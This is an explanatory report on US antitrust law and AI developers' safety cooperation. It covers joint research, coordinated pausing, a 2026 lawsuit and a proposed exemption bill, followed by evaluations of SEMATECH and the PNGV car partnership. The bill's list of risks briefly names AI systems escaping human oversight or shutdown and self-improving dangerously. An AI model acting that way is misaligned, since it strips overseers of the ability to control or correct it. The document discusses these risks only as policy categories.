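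Developers could also tell one another about safety failures and near-misses. The Act covers exchanges of research information, but an incident report that included launch dates or pricing plans could help rivals coordinate commercially. The Act also guarantees rule-of-reason treatment to companies making or performing a contract, while an engineer who finds a dangerous flaw may want to telephone someone at another company without one. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* similarly objects that formal contracts often don't suit research that moves this fast, so the notification procedure will seldom be available. Companies could partly solve this problem by signing a general agreement in advance and reporting incidents under it.

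Pooling *compute*, the processing power needed to train and run models, would let smaller developers do safety tests they could not otherwise afford. The Act allows a venture to operate shared facilities, so a common data centre for safety research should qualify, but an agreement to limit how much compute each member used for its own products would not.

The law protects companies less when they set common safety standards than when they do joint research. The 2004 extension covers only organisations that are open, balance the interests of those affected, allow appeals and work by consensus. The standards body that some developers are planning would have to meet these conditions. Even then, only the organisation and its full-time staff would be protected from treble damages. Companies that help write a standard and stand to benefit from it would remain liable for treble damages if the work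 broke the law. Developers who want legal protection for themselves would therefore do better to form a research venture than a standards body.

A safety motive does not exempt an agreement that is commercial in substance from antitrust law. Felstead gives the example of two developers who agree not to sell their safest models below a certain price, so that both can afford to continue safety research. This is price fixing, and a court would condemn it per se. If two developers agreed to avoid duplicating work by having one serve businesses and the other consumers, they would be dividing the market.

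A consortium like SEMATECH could do most AI safety research under existing antitrust law, as long as its members signed a contract and did not interfere with one another's products.

### Agreeing to pause

An agreement to pause development does interfere with products. Felstead examines coordinated pausing, a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Evaluators test the most capable models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and releasing similar models, and holds back related research. The other developers are told about the failure and also stop work on similar models. The developers resume once the danger has been analysed, precautions are in place and agreed safety thresholds have been met.

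Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in what obliges the developers to stop.

Developers that pause voluntarily promise nothing and stop only because of public pressure. The antitrust risk is low, because section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement and courts have refused to treat companies as conspirators merely for following one another's lead. But a developer that pauses alone may lose its place to a less careful rival. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a 2023 open letter called on all developers to pause training for six months, and none did.

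Under a pausing agreement, AI developers contract with one another to have their models tested, report failures, and all stop when any of them has a failure. In form, this is a group of competitors agreeing to restrict output, so a court might well find it illegal per se.

The mutual auditor is meant to avoid a contract between competitors. Each developer signs separately with the same outside auditor and promises to pause if the auditor reports a failure in its own model or another developer's. One company's failure would still keep another company's products off the market. Felstead sees a possible argument for the rule of reason in *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 case about college football. The Supreme Court declined to apply the per se test there because teams must agree on some rules to have a game. The comparison is rather weak, since a developer can sell a model without its rivals'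 help, and the NCAA still lost the case.

Finally, a law could require developers to pause. Companies that obey a legal order are not conspiring, so pausing would not violate antitrust law, but Congress would first have to pass such a law.

For rivals to trust a pause, it needs firm commitments, notification, verification and some penalty for cheating. Felstead observes that in the two contractual versions, the same features would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were. Voluntary pausing is legally safer largely because it lacks these features.

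Persuading a court to use the rule of reason might not be enough either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings and other risks to the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead accepts that a court might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. A company's lawyers would still hesitate to risk years of litigation on that possibility.

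The 1984 Act does not cover a joint pause, because it excludes agreements that restrict members' production or their other research. Felstead's 2025 paper suggests amending the Act to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, through a transparent, time-limited process that is open to review.

A lawsuit may soon test how legally safe the voluntary version is. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of their products. The complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements and contains no internal documents. It describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

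The supposed proposal was an essay that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published on 12 September. He called for slower development and said that some safety conversations between companies would need an antitrust waiver. Two days later Sam Altman of OpenAI said the company did not intend to wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating. They do not claim that the safety concerns are false.

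The statements by themselves are fairly weak evidence of the alleged pact, because companies can work together on safety without agreeing to slow down. But the case shows that companies can be sued for treble damages even if they never signed an agreement to pause, and that their requests for legal protection can be used against them.

### Federal guidance

From 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC had general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. These included "safety zones" for ventures that the agencies would normally presume lawful. One covered ventures whose members together held no more than 20 percent of the market. Another covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes for it.

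The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. Felstead doubts that the safety zones would have helped the leading AI developers, which are few and large. The general approach was probably more useful to them, because the agencies had promised to apply the rule of reason to restrictions reasonably necessary to a genuine joint project, even those of a kind that courts might otherwise condemn per se.

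The agencies have since asked for public comments on new guidelines, and several respondents, including the research organisation RAND, urged them to address AI. The agencies had issued nothing on AI by the summer of 2026. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether safety cooperation needed clearer guidance or fitted within existing law.

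Companies can also request a business review, in which they ask the Justice Department whether it would sue over a particular plan. The department may reply that it does not currently intend to sue, that it would sue, or that it declines to say. The process often takes months, and even a favourable answer does not bind the department or stop anyone else from suing.

Supporters of a new law prefer cybersecurity as a precedent. Companies were once reluctant to warn competitors about hacking threats, so in April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that antitrust law should not prevent such warnings. Private plaintiffs could still sue, however, and in December 2015 Congress passed an explicit exemption for sharing this information.

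### The proposed exemption

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a similar exemption for AI on 23 July 2026. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced it in the House. Their bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), applies to six kinds of risk:

- theft, distillation or dangerous use of AI by hostile countries
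- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- loss of people's ability to oversee or shut down an AI system
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers
- unauthorised access that does so or that benefits a hostile country

*Distillation* means training a model on another model's answers in order to copy its abilities.

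The bill would let companies exchange information or assistance about these risks without breaking antitrust law. Assistance includes hardware and personnel, so the bill would cover pooled compute and engineers on loan, like SEMATECH's assignees. It would not cover joint work on harms outside the list, such as models that discriminate between job applicants. Unlike the 1984 Act, it does not require a contract, so an engineer who found a flaw could report it to another company without waiting for one to be signed.

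The bill would also let companies agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI. They would have to notify the Justice Department in writing beforehand, explaining the risk and the scope of the restriction, but would not need its permission. These provisions are looser than Felstead's suggested amendment because they set no limit on how long a delay may last and keep the notices secret. The 1984 Act, by contrast, requires the government to publish the names of a venture's members.

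Under the bill, a company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce one of the listed risks, though an insubstantial part of its conduct could serve another purpose. Companies receiving information would need internal controls to limit other uses of it. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to make the risks worse overall. The bill also rules out price fixing, market division and boycotts, but that clause covers only the exchange of information and assistance. In delay agreements, only the exclusive-purpose test would guard against such conduct.

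The House version had nine co-sponsors by late July, five Republicans and four Democrats, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026). The bill-tracking site wtfvote.us lists the Senate version under the Judiciary Committee. Supporters also tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill. Latta offered an earlier text as a House amendment, and Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill. None of these measures was in force when the consumers sued in September.

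Developers say they need the exemption for legal certainty. A Just Security article by people who helped develop the proposal reports that company lawyers cannot confidently let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies. Its best evidence is testimony from Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meserole said that, because of antitrust concerns, members had been very cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation and had not discussed how to counter it at all. This shows that lawyers are holding back cooperation, but not that the law forbids it. The article acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also play a part, and that some exchanges of information are presumably already legal.

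In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request a "ruse" and propose a way to organise safety talks until Washington takes the lead. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller is less hostile to the companies but agrees that they have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. He describes several existing routes, which offer different amounts of protection and oversight.

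Others distrust the companies' motives. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI developer Cohere, argued that dominant companies would get to write the safety rules for everyone (Mills 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). By October the objection had spread beyond the FTC, judging by the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. "Moat" is business slang for whatever keeps competitors out.

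The critics have a strong case on joint research, because most of it is probably legal now and clearer guidance from the agencies would remove much of the remaining doubt. Their case is weaker on pauses, where the legal danger is real. But an exemption would also be easiest to abuse for a pause, since a developer that has fallen behind gains from any delay its rivals accept. Under the Schiff–Banks bill, that developer would have to prove that catching up was at most an insubstantial part of its purpose. This might be so hard that careful lawyers would advise against relying on the exemption for a pause.

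## Whether SEMATECH worked

People may judge SEMATECH by whether it met its technical goals, helped its members, revived the American chip industry, or was worth about $850 million of public money, and it could have succeeded by some of these measures but not others. GAO praised the consortium in 1992, saying it could improve an industry's technology. Irwin and Klenow mainly studied how much its members spent on research. Reason's *No Thanks For Sharing* presented their research as showing that GAO had been wrong, but a company can spend less on research and still have better technology.

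### The technical goals

The Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH described the original plan in 1989. SEMATECH would show that year that it could make chips with 0.8-micron lines at factory scale and high yield, begin applying 0.5-micron technology at factory scale in 1990, and then help the industry regain world leadership. The last phase required 0.35-micron technology, which was originally due at the end of 1992. According to GAO's *SEMATECH's Start-up Activities*, SEMATECH postponed it to mid-1993 after estimating how long it would take to catch up with foreign competitors and overtake them.

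It then seemed to make up the lost time. In July 1992, GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* found that the consortium appeared to be on schedule to demonstrate 0.35-micron manufacturing by the end of that year, using only American equipment. It had already made 0.5-micron devices on 150-millimetre wafers. On the newer 200-millimetre wafers, it had shown that each machine could carry out at least one part of the process.

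This was less than the first plan had promised, since it is easier to show that each machine can do its own job than to run them all together as a high-yield factory. GAO was also making a forecast, and it relied mainly on written answers from SEMATECH, its members and the Defense Department. Clark McFadden, a lawyer who introduced a later National Research Council panel on SEMATECH, said the consortium had met its technology goals but did not go through them.

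SEMATECH did not achieve world leadership by 1992. The consortium and several of its members told GAO that the new technology would only bring American equipment level with Japan's. In September 1992, GAO concluded that SEMATECH's mission was too ambitious for five years and $200 million a year. One member defended the goals as a way to motivate the staff, which is reasonable, but Congress had also used them to judge what it would get for its money.

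The firm VLSI Research gave GAO a more direct measure of manufacturing skill, probe yield, which is the percentage of chips that pass the last electrical test before the manufacturer cuts them from the wafer.

| Year | US yield (%) | Japanese yield (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 60 | 75 | 15 |
| 1987 | 60 | 79 | 19 |
| 1988 | 67 | 81 | 14 |
| 1989 | 74 | 85 | 11 |
| 1990 | 80 | 89 | 9 |
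| 1991 | 84 | 93 | 9 |

VLSI Research credited SEMATECH with narrowing the gap between American and Japanese factories. The improvement was valuable. In 1986, a Japanese factory got 25 percent more working chips than an American factory from the same number produced, but by 1991 it got only 11 percent more. But the timing doesn't fit SEMATECH's work very well. The gap shrank by eight points between 1987 and 1989 and by only two points afterwards. SEMATECH did not finish its first chips until March 1989, and it had signed only three contracts with suppliers by the middle of that year. American chipmakers probably made most of the early improvement in their own factories, after comparing their results with Japan's.

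### What the members gained

In the first half of 1992, GAO asked all 14 original members whether SEMATECH had repaid their investment, and 13 replied. Advanced Micro Devices, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Motorola, National Semiconductor and NCR said they were at least breaking even. NCR said it had introduced new technology 9 to 12 months sooner because of SEMATECH. AT&T and Texas Instruments said they first broke even or better in 1991. Harris and LSI Logic, which both left the consortium, said they had received less than they expected. Digital Equipment, Intel and Rockwell gave examples of benefits but no overall answer.

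The best-known figure nevertheless came from Intel, which estimated that it had saved $200 million to $300 million. Irwin and Klenow took this estimate from a May 1992 trade magazine article, which also said that Intel invested about $17 million a year. Some later accounts treat the $17 million as Intel's total contribution, which would mean a return of about twelve to one or more. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the maximum dues were $15 million a year and Intel was one of the largest members. At $17 million a year, Intel would have invested $68 million over four years or $85 million over five, so its estimate implies savings of between $2.40 and $4.40 for every dollar invested.

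That would still be an excellent return. But Intel made the estimate itself, and Irwin and Klenow do not explain how the company separated SEMATECH's contribution from improvements it would have made anyway.

Savings on particular machines are easier to trace. SEMATECH developed a *cost-of-ownership model*, which adds up a machine's purchase price, its running costs and the cost of the wafers it ruins. At least eight members adopted it. According to the model, improvements to one company's machine for depositing tungsten saved more than $2 million a year per machine in full use, while improvements to another company's tungsten-etching machine saved $180,000. A chipmaker with several such machines could recover a large part of its dues from one successful project.

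Economists had made few attempts to add up these benefits. *Quantifying the private returns to collaborative research* (Link and Finan, 1997) attributes the lack of detailed case studies partly to a belief among consortium managers and member companies that such studies would not be rigorous. Flamm and Wang describe a study in which Link, Teece and Finan calculated the members' internal rate of return on a sample of SEMATECH projects finished by April 1993. An internal rate of return is the interest rate a bank would have to pay to match an investment. A project that costs $100 and brings in $120 a year later has a return of 20 percent.

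This kind of calculation can show whether finished projects paid off for the members. It is a weaker guide to the whole consortium, because the projects that finished first were probably shorter and safer. This may not have mattered much at SEMATECH. *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium* reports that about 80 percent of SEMATECH's research money went to projects meant to produce usable results within one to three years. But the calculation covers only the members, so it cannot show whether the public gained.

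John Horrigan's study of share prices included some non-members. Such studies compare how shares moved after an announcement with how they would have been expected to move without it. Members that used their own chips, such as IBM, may have gained more than those that were mainly chipmakers, because competition forced chipmakers to pass their savings on to customers and IBM was partly its own customer. The method measures only how the news changed investors' expectations, so it misses any benefit they had already anticipated, and those expectations may have been wrong.

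### Irwin and Klenow's estimate

Irwin and Klenow tried to measure how membership changed what companies did. They took American firms from Compustat, a database of company accounts, if their main business was semiconductors and they reported their research spending. This gave them 689 annual observations of 71 firms from 1970 to 1993. Only six of SEMATECH's 14 members qualified: Advanced Micro Devices, Intel, LSI Logic, Micron, National Semiconductor and Texas Instruments. The sample excluded IBM, AT&T and the other members that Horrigan found had gained the most.

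The simple averages suggest that membership did not raise research spending. Before 1988, the six members spent 10.5 percent of their sales on research and the other firms spent 7.4 percent. From 1988, the members averaged 11.4 percent and the others 11.3 percent. But many new companies had entered the industry in the 1980s. If they spent a larger share of their sales on research than the firms they replaced, the non-member average would have risen even if no company changed its behaviour.

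Irwin and Klenow therefore used a regression, a statistical method for separating several influences on one quantity:

research share = firm effect + year effect + age effect + ρ × last year's research share + δ × membership

The research share is research spending, including SEMATECH dues, divided by sales. The firm effect allows for some companies always doing more research than others, and the year effect allows for industry-wide booms and slumps. The age effect is included because young companies often spend on research before they have much to sell. Membership is 1 in the years when a firm belonged to SEMATECH and 0 otherwise, so δ is the effect of belonging.

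They estimated δ in four ways, using two periods and weighting firms either equally or by assets. The published estimates for research as a share of sales ranged from −1.0 to −1.8 percentage points. All were more than twice their standard errors in size, a common rule of thumb for an effect unlikely to be due to chance.

Irwin and Klenow took 1.4 percentage points as a typical value for how much SEMATECH lowered its members' research spending as a share of sales. The six members had sales of $20.7 billion in 1991 and spent $2.2 billion, or about 10.6 percent, on research. By this estimate, they would have spent 12 percent, or $2.5 billion, without SEMATECH, so the consortium reduced their spending by about $300 million a year. Irwin and Klenow concluded that members saved money by no longer duplicating one another's research.

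This is a very large saving for SEMATECH to have produced. It amounts to $50 million of research at each of the six firms, equal to more than a fifth of the consortium's entire $233 million budget that year. A company can cancel its own project as soon as the consortium takes it over, so the savings could have come before any results. Even so, the figure seems high for a consortium that had wasted much of its first two years. In early 1991 GAO reported that most of SEMATECH's projects were not due to finish until late that year or 1992.

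The members' answers also suggest that SEMATECH reduced their research spending, but by less than the regression estimated. Irwin and Klenow asked all 14 members how SEMATECH had affected their total research spending, and five replied. Three said it had made no difference, because the dues came out of an unchanged research budget, and two said they had been able to spend less.

The comparison also has two limits that Irwin and Klenow acknowledge. First, it measures only how members changed relative to other firms, so if SEMATECH caused non-members to do more research, the regression would show this as a fall among members. Second, firms chose whether to join. The firm effects allow for permanent differences between members and non-members, but not for a company that joined because it already planned to change its spending. Irwin and Klenow tried to correct for this by using company size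 to predict membership, but size was not much help.

Their other results are less informative. Membership seemed to raise profits by 5 to 7 percent of sales. Savings on research should have raised profits by only about 1.4 percent of sales, so something else must explain most of the increase. The effect on investment was positive but too small to distinguish from chance. Members' labour productivity grew by 13.1 percent a year from 1988, compared with 8.9 percent for non-members, but productivity varied too much from year to year for the regression to show that SEMATECH caused the difference.

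### Flamm and Wang's re-analysis

Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data and could not reproduce many of the published results. They found that Irwin and Klenow had swapped two sets of columns, labelling research divided by assets as research divided by sales and vice versa. The correct figures for research divided by sales were still negative, between −1.0 and −1.5 points.

Flamm and Wang also found that one of these figures was wrong by a factor of 100. The published effect was −1.04 percentage points when all firms counted equally, and they say it should have been −0.0104, which is practically zero. The correction is probably right. Although they could have confused their units, since −1.04 percent equals −0.0104, they also got a figure close to zero, 0.07, when they left out the firms that neither made nor designed integrated circuits.

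The sample was another problem, because Irwin and Klenow had compared a few large chipmakers with many small and very different companies. Eleven of the 71 firms, including all six SEMATECH members, made a broad range of integrated circuits. Another 27 made a narrower range of circuits, and 11 made only simple devices such as single transistors. Ten designed chips but did not manufacture them, and 12 had no direct part in semiconductor production.

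Flamm and Wang removed the unsuitable firms, added 46 others and extended the data to 1998. The table shows some of their estimates of δ in percentage points of sales, with standard errors in brackets. "Chipmakers" here means manufacturers of integrated circuits.

| Firms and period | All firms count equally | Weighted by assets |
|---|---|---|
| All 71 firms to 1993, as published | −1.04 (0.56) | −1.53 (0.45) |
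| The same, re-estimated | −0.01 (0.56) | −1.53 (0.52) |
| Chipmakers to 1993 | −0.68 (0.71) | −1.52 (0.55) |
| Chipmakers and chip designers to 1993 | 0.07 (0.80) | −1.21 (0.52) |
| Chipmakers to 1998 | −3.96 (5.04) | −2.25 (0.69) |
| Chipmakers and chip designers to 1998 | −6.53 (8.47) | −3.70 (1.37) |

Adding data made the estimates less precise, though it normally does the opposite. The results that count all firms equally are too erratic to be useful. The weighted results are all negative and look more reliable, but they depend mostly on the largest companies.

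The long-run effect would be larger than these figures, because a firm's research this year partly depends on what it did last year. Flamm and Wang calculate it as δ / (1 − ρ). For the chipmakers and designers through 1993, δ is −1.21 and ρ is 0.36, so research falls by about 1.9 percent of sales.

Estimating the influence of last year's research share together with a separate effect for each firm also gives biased results unless the data cover many years. Flamm and Wang corrected for this by looking at changes from one year to the next and using older figures to predict last year's change. This moved the weighted effect for chipmakers to 1993 from −1.52 to 0.05, with a standard error of more than 1. The correction removes the bias but leaves the estimates too imprecise to confirm a fall or rule one out.

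Flamm and Wang also allowed the effect to vary over time, because SEMATECH changed so much in its early years. The effect stood out in 1998, when members spent less on research than the model would otherwise predict, by about 5 or 6 percent of sales. Research spending jumped across the industry that year, and Flamm and Wang speculate that members could hold back because of what SEMATECH had already done, while other firms had to spend heavily to catch up. New foreign members may also have brought in extra resources. Because the result depends so heavily on one unusual year, it is weak evidence about the consortium as a whole.

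Flamm was also unsure about the direction of the effect. At the National Research Council panel, he said that members did about as much research as non-members, but he and Wang wrote in the same volume that SEMATECH seems to have reduced members' research spending somewhat. He also asked how companies had recorded their dues. If a company replaced some of its own research with dues and recorded the dues under another heading, it would appear to have cut its research spending when it had only moved the money. NCR told GAO that it counted its dues as research, but NCR was not one of the six members in the sample.

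Irwin and Klenow's finding still supports the conclusion that SEMATECH probably reduced its members' research spending a little, or at least did not raise it much, but their figure of $300 million a year is not a reliable measurement. Even if spending definitely fell, that would not show why members cooperated, for the theoretical reasons that Flamm and Wang gave.

Flamm and Wang also looked at toolmakers, since much of SEMATECH's money went to them. Research spending generally seemed higher at firms in SEMI/SEMATECH, the suppliers' organisation, but the margins of error were again too large to support a conclusion.

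### Why the industry recovered

American chipmakers regained much of the market share they had lost. Gordon Moore told the panel that Japan's share had overtaken America's before the American share recovered. He thought SEMATECH was one of many factors in the recovery.

Much of the recovery began too early for SEMATECH to have caused it. Irwin and Klenow point out that the industry's profits started to rise in 1988, when the consortium had barely begun work. They also note that by about that time the dollar had fallen sharply, a trade agreement with Japan had limited foreign competition, and microprocessors were becoming more important than memory chips in the chip market. They suggest that these changes may explain most of the recovery.

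The cheaper dollar clearly helped. By 1992, according to VLSI Research, it cost about the same to process a wafer in America as in Japan. The firm attributed this mainly to the stronger yen and to higher Japanese costs for labour, land and finance. It also cited American factories' better use of their equipment, for which it credited SEMATECH. This suggests that SEMATECH helped, but was a secondary cause.

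The effect of the trade agreement is harder to judge. Less competition from Japan would have helped American firms most directly in memory chips, but by 1986 only two American merchant chipmakers still made DRAMs, the standard type of memory chip. The agreement could have greatly helped those two firms without explaining a recovery across the whole industry.

The move to microprocessors best explains why American chipmakers' market share rose. Intel had abandoned DRAMs and concentrated on microprocessors. As customers spent more on microprocessors, the American share of the whole chip market would have risen even if American factories had become no more efficient. The gain came from choosing and designing products well, and SEMATECH stayed out of both.

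None of this explains the recovery of American toolmakers as well, because factories need equipment whatever kind of chip they make. The five largest American toolmakers gained market share in 1991, after years of decline for the industry. By 1992 Motorola planned to buy almost 80 percent of the equipment for one new factory from American suppliers, although it had expected to buy most of it abroad. Intel planned to buy an extra $150 million of American equipment and materials.

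The toolmakers' products also seem to have improved. In 15 years of surveys by VLSI Research, chipmakers had complained about equipment breakdowns more than anything else, but in the 1990 survey this complaint fell to sixth place. SEMATECH had spent much of its effort on making machines more reliable, so it probably deserves some of the credit.

There are still reasons for caution about crediting SEMATECH with the toolmakers' improvement. Intel's $150 million was small compared with a world equipment market of about $10 billion, and members may have bought American machines partly because they wanted the suppliers to survive. Only two of the seven member executives GAO interviewed in early 1991 said their companies were considering important American machines that they would not have considered before SEMATECH. AT&T also warned that American chipmakers tended to hold or regain market share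 in recessions and lose it in recoveries, so a good year in 1991 was weak evidence of lasting improvement. In its July 1992 report, GAO found that American firms had stopped losing market share, but could not tell how much of the improvement was due to SEMATECH.

### Whether the public money was justified

Judging the subsidy would require comparing its cost with all its effects, including cheaper chips for customers and benefits to firms that never joined. None of the three main studies of SEMATECH attempted this. Irwin and Klenow described their own work as only a small step towards it.

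Moore thought the government had made a very good investment, because Intel was by then paying more in tax every quarter than the government had put into SEMATECH in total. But most of that tax had little to do with SEMATECH. Intel's highest estimate of its savings from SEMATECH was $300 million over several years, only about a third of the tax it was paying each quarter.

GAO was favourable but more careful. It judged that SEMATECH had shown how such a consortium could improve an industry's technology while the government made sure the consortium was well managed. However, it warned that SEMATECH's success might not create many more American jobs, because better manufacturing methods might lead to production abroad. Members were building factories in Europe and Asia and forming alliances with foreign competitors. IBM was developing memory chips with Toshiba and Siemens, and Texas Instruments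 with Hitachi.

The military benefit was also uncertain. SEMATECH's members supplied about 70 percent of the semiconductors in American military systems, so a stronger industry would probably have helped the Defense Department. But by mid-1992 the department had not updated the 1987 study of its dependence on foreign chips, which had been the main reason for the programme, so it had no new measure of whether that dependence had fallen.

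SEMATECH clearly wasted some of its money. In 1989 it cut back its plans to make memory chips but could not cancel all its orders for specialised machines. By the end of 1991 it had surplus equipment that had cost $55.2 million, though about a quarter of that was for GCA steppers that members had tested as planned. It sold one memory tester for $105,000 little more than two years after buying it for $500,000.

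The best argument for the subsidy is that SEMATECH might not have existed without it. McFadden thought the firms would probably not have formed the consortium alone, because government involvement created urgency and made companies afraid of being left out. According to DARPA, many experts in 1987 thought rival firms could not cooperate at all. Irwin and Klenow thought the firms had enough reason to cooperate without public money. That may be true of an established consortium, but in 1987 nobody knew whether this one would work. This is a stronger argument for paying to start SEMATECH than for paying half its costs for most of a decade.

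GAO also found that the government had never set criteria for deciding when SEMATECH had done its job. It suggested that Congress could end the funding once American firms had caught up with Japanese ones in equipment, costs and yields, or reduce the government's share a little each year. A gradual reduction would also have tested how much the members valued the research while the government could still change its plans.

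### What the members' own payments show

The end of the subsidy provided such a test. Members knew it was coming. In July 1995, GAO's *SEMATECH Enhanced Disclosure* advised the consortium to disclose that it would not seek certain government funding after 1996, because losing that funding would significantly reduce its income. The members continued anyway and paid more than before. Flamm and Wang consider this the only certain evidence about SEMATECH's value, since many members must have found it worth having.

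This is better evidence than a survey, because the companies were spending their own money. Their earlier statements were a poor guide. In 1992, 10 of the 12 remaining members told GAO, or indicated, that they would not pay more if federal support fell from $100 million a year to $80 million. Texas Instruments said that any increase would have to be taken from other work, such as developing new products. But GAO was collecting these answers for the senator who chaired the defence appropriations subcommittee, so the members had good reason to sound unwilling.

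However, the firms that kept paying were those that had already decided to stay. Moore was disappointed that almost no new American companies had joined, even though the number of chip companies had grown rapidly. SEMATECH had made joining harder by requiring new members, until at least 1992, to pay dues for every year since the consortium began. The rule was meant to stop companies from waiting to see whether SEMATECH succeeded, but a small firm that applied in the consortium's fifth year would have owed several million dollars.

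What the members were paying for had also changed somewhat. SEMATECH's work increasingly included the move to 300-millimetre wafers, and foreign companies shared the cost of that work. The members had also inherited a working organisation, with buildings and equipment that public money had helped to buy. SEMATECH spent $214 million on facilities and other capital costs from 1988 to 1992. A company might gladly pay to keep such a consortium running even if it would not have paid the full cost of starting it.

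The members' decision to continue after the subsidy ended, when they were paying the full cost themselves, is good evidence that the research was then worth that much to them. It does not show whether the same was true of the earlier, subsidized research, or how much customers and non-members gained in either period. Suppose a year's research costs $200 million and is worth $120 million to the members. They will pay for it if the government covers half, but they would not pay the whole bill. The research is then worth its cost to the country only if other people gain at least $80 million from it.

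## What the vehicle partnership and Japan's consortia achieved

PNGV, the American carmakers' partnership with the government, is easier to judge than SEMATECH because it had a numerical target and almost yearly reviews by a National Research Council panel. It met its deadlines for choosing technologies and building concept cars, but it ended without producing a car for sale.

The vehicle partnership's first goal was to make American car manufacturing more competitive. GAO concluded in March 2000 that it was too early to tell whether the partnership had done so, and that its effect would be hard to separate from other causes. The goal also became harder to interpret after Chrysler merged with the German company Daimler-Benz in 1998.

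The second goal, applying useful results to ordinary cars, went better. General Motors put a lightweight composite bed on its 2001 Silverado pickup, and Ford used more aluminium in its Lincoln LS. GAO did not check whether federal research had led to either change. In 2001 the National Research Council was most impressed by the three companies' plans to sell hybrid pickups and sport utility vehicles within two or three years. The hybrids would use 10 to 30 percent less fuel than the standard versions.

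Improving large vehicles saves a lot of fuel. A truck that gets 15 miles to the gallon burns 1,000 gallons in 15,000 miles, so a 20 percent cut in fuel use saves 200 gallons. The same percentage cut saves only 100 gallons in a car that gets 30 miles to the gallon.

### The three concept cars

For the third goal, the highly efficient family car, each company unveiled its own concept car between December 1999 and February 2000. All three were hybrids with small diesel engines that shut down when the car stopped.

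| | Ford Prodigy | GM Precept | DaimlerChrysler ESX3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected miles per gallon | 70 | 80 | 72 |
| Diesel engine | 1.2 litres | 1.3 litres | 1.5 litres |
| Battery | Nickel metal hydride | Nickel metal hydride, later lithium polymer | Lithium-ion |
| Body | Mostly aluminium | Mostly aluminium | Plastic panels on an aluminium frame |

An ordinary family saloon did about 27 miles to the gallon, so the concept cars' projected mileage was between 2.6 and 3 times as high. The National Research Council noted in its 2000 review that nobody had yet run tests to confirm the projections, but it still called the cars an outstanding industry effort.

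They were also expensive. DaimlerChrysler estimated that a production version of the ESX3 would sell for $7,500 more than a conventional car. The company thought the car's plastic body would be cheaper to make than a steel one, so the extra cost presumably came mostly from the hybrid drive and the battery. Batteries in general were projected to cost at least three times PNGV's target.

Few buyers would have recovered the ESX3's higher price through fuel savings. The car would have saved about 2,300 gallons over 100,000 miles, the minimum life PNGV had set for it. Petrol would have had to cost more than $3.20 a gallon for the savings to cover the difference, well above what Americans were paying.

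The emissions problem was just as serious. Diesel engines use less fuel than petrol engines but give off more soot and nitrogen oxides. The usual way to reduce nitrogen oxides, feeding some exhaust back through the engine, can increase soot. At the end of 1999 the Environmental Protection Agency, itself a member of PNGV, announced new "Tier 2" limits on both that were much stricter than the carmakers had expected when they joined. The companies designed their concept cars with Tier 2 in mind but had not worked out how to clean the exhaust well enough to comply. Switching to petrol engines would have made that easier but could have cut fuel economy by a quarter, bringing an 80-mile-per-gallon car down to 60.

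By 2000 the reviewers considered the cost requirement clearly unattainable by 2004. A year later they wrote that no reasonable amount of funding would ensure that PNGV met all of its third goal, and that this had been clear for some time. The carmakers said they lacked talented people and new ideas more than money.

A target below 80 miles per gallon would have kept most of the fuel savings. *Major Crosscutting Issues*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2000 review, compares fuel use over 15,000 miles, or a year's driving. The ordinary saloon, at 27 miles per gallon, would burn 560 gallons and the 80-mile-per-gallon car about 190. The chapter gives 310 gallons for a 60-mile-per-gallon car, but this must be the amount saved, because such a car would burn 250 gallons. Going from 27 to 60 miles per gallon therefore saves about 310 gallons a year, while going from 60 to 80 saves only about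 60 more. The review panel favoured whatever balance of fuel economy and price would sell the most cars.

### Why good reviews did not lead to a car for sale

The carmakers had agreed to build production prototypes by 2004, meaning cars they could manufacture economically within three to five years, but they had never promised to sell them. When GAO pointed out that consumers were unlikely to see such a car soon, the Department of Commerce replied that the companies would decide whether to sell one once a market developed.

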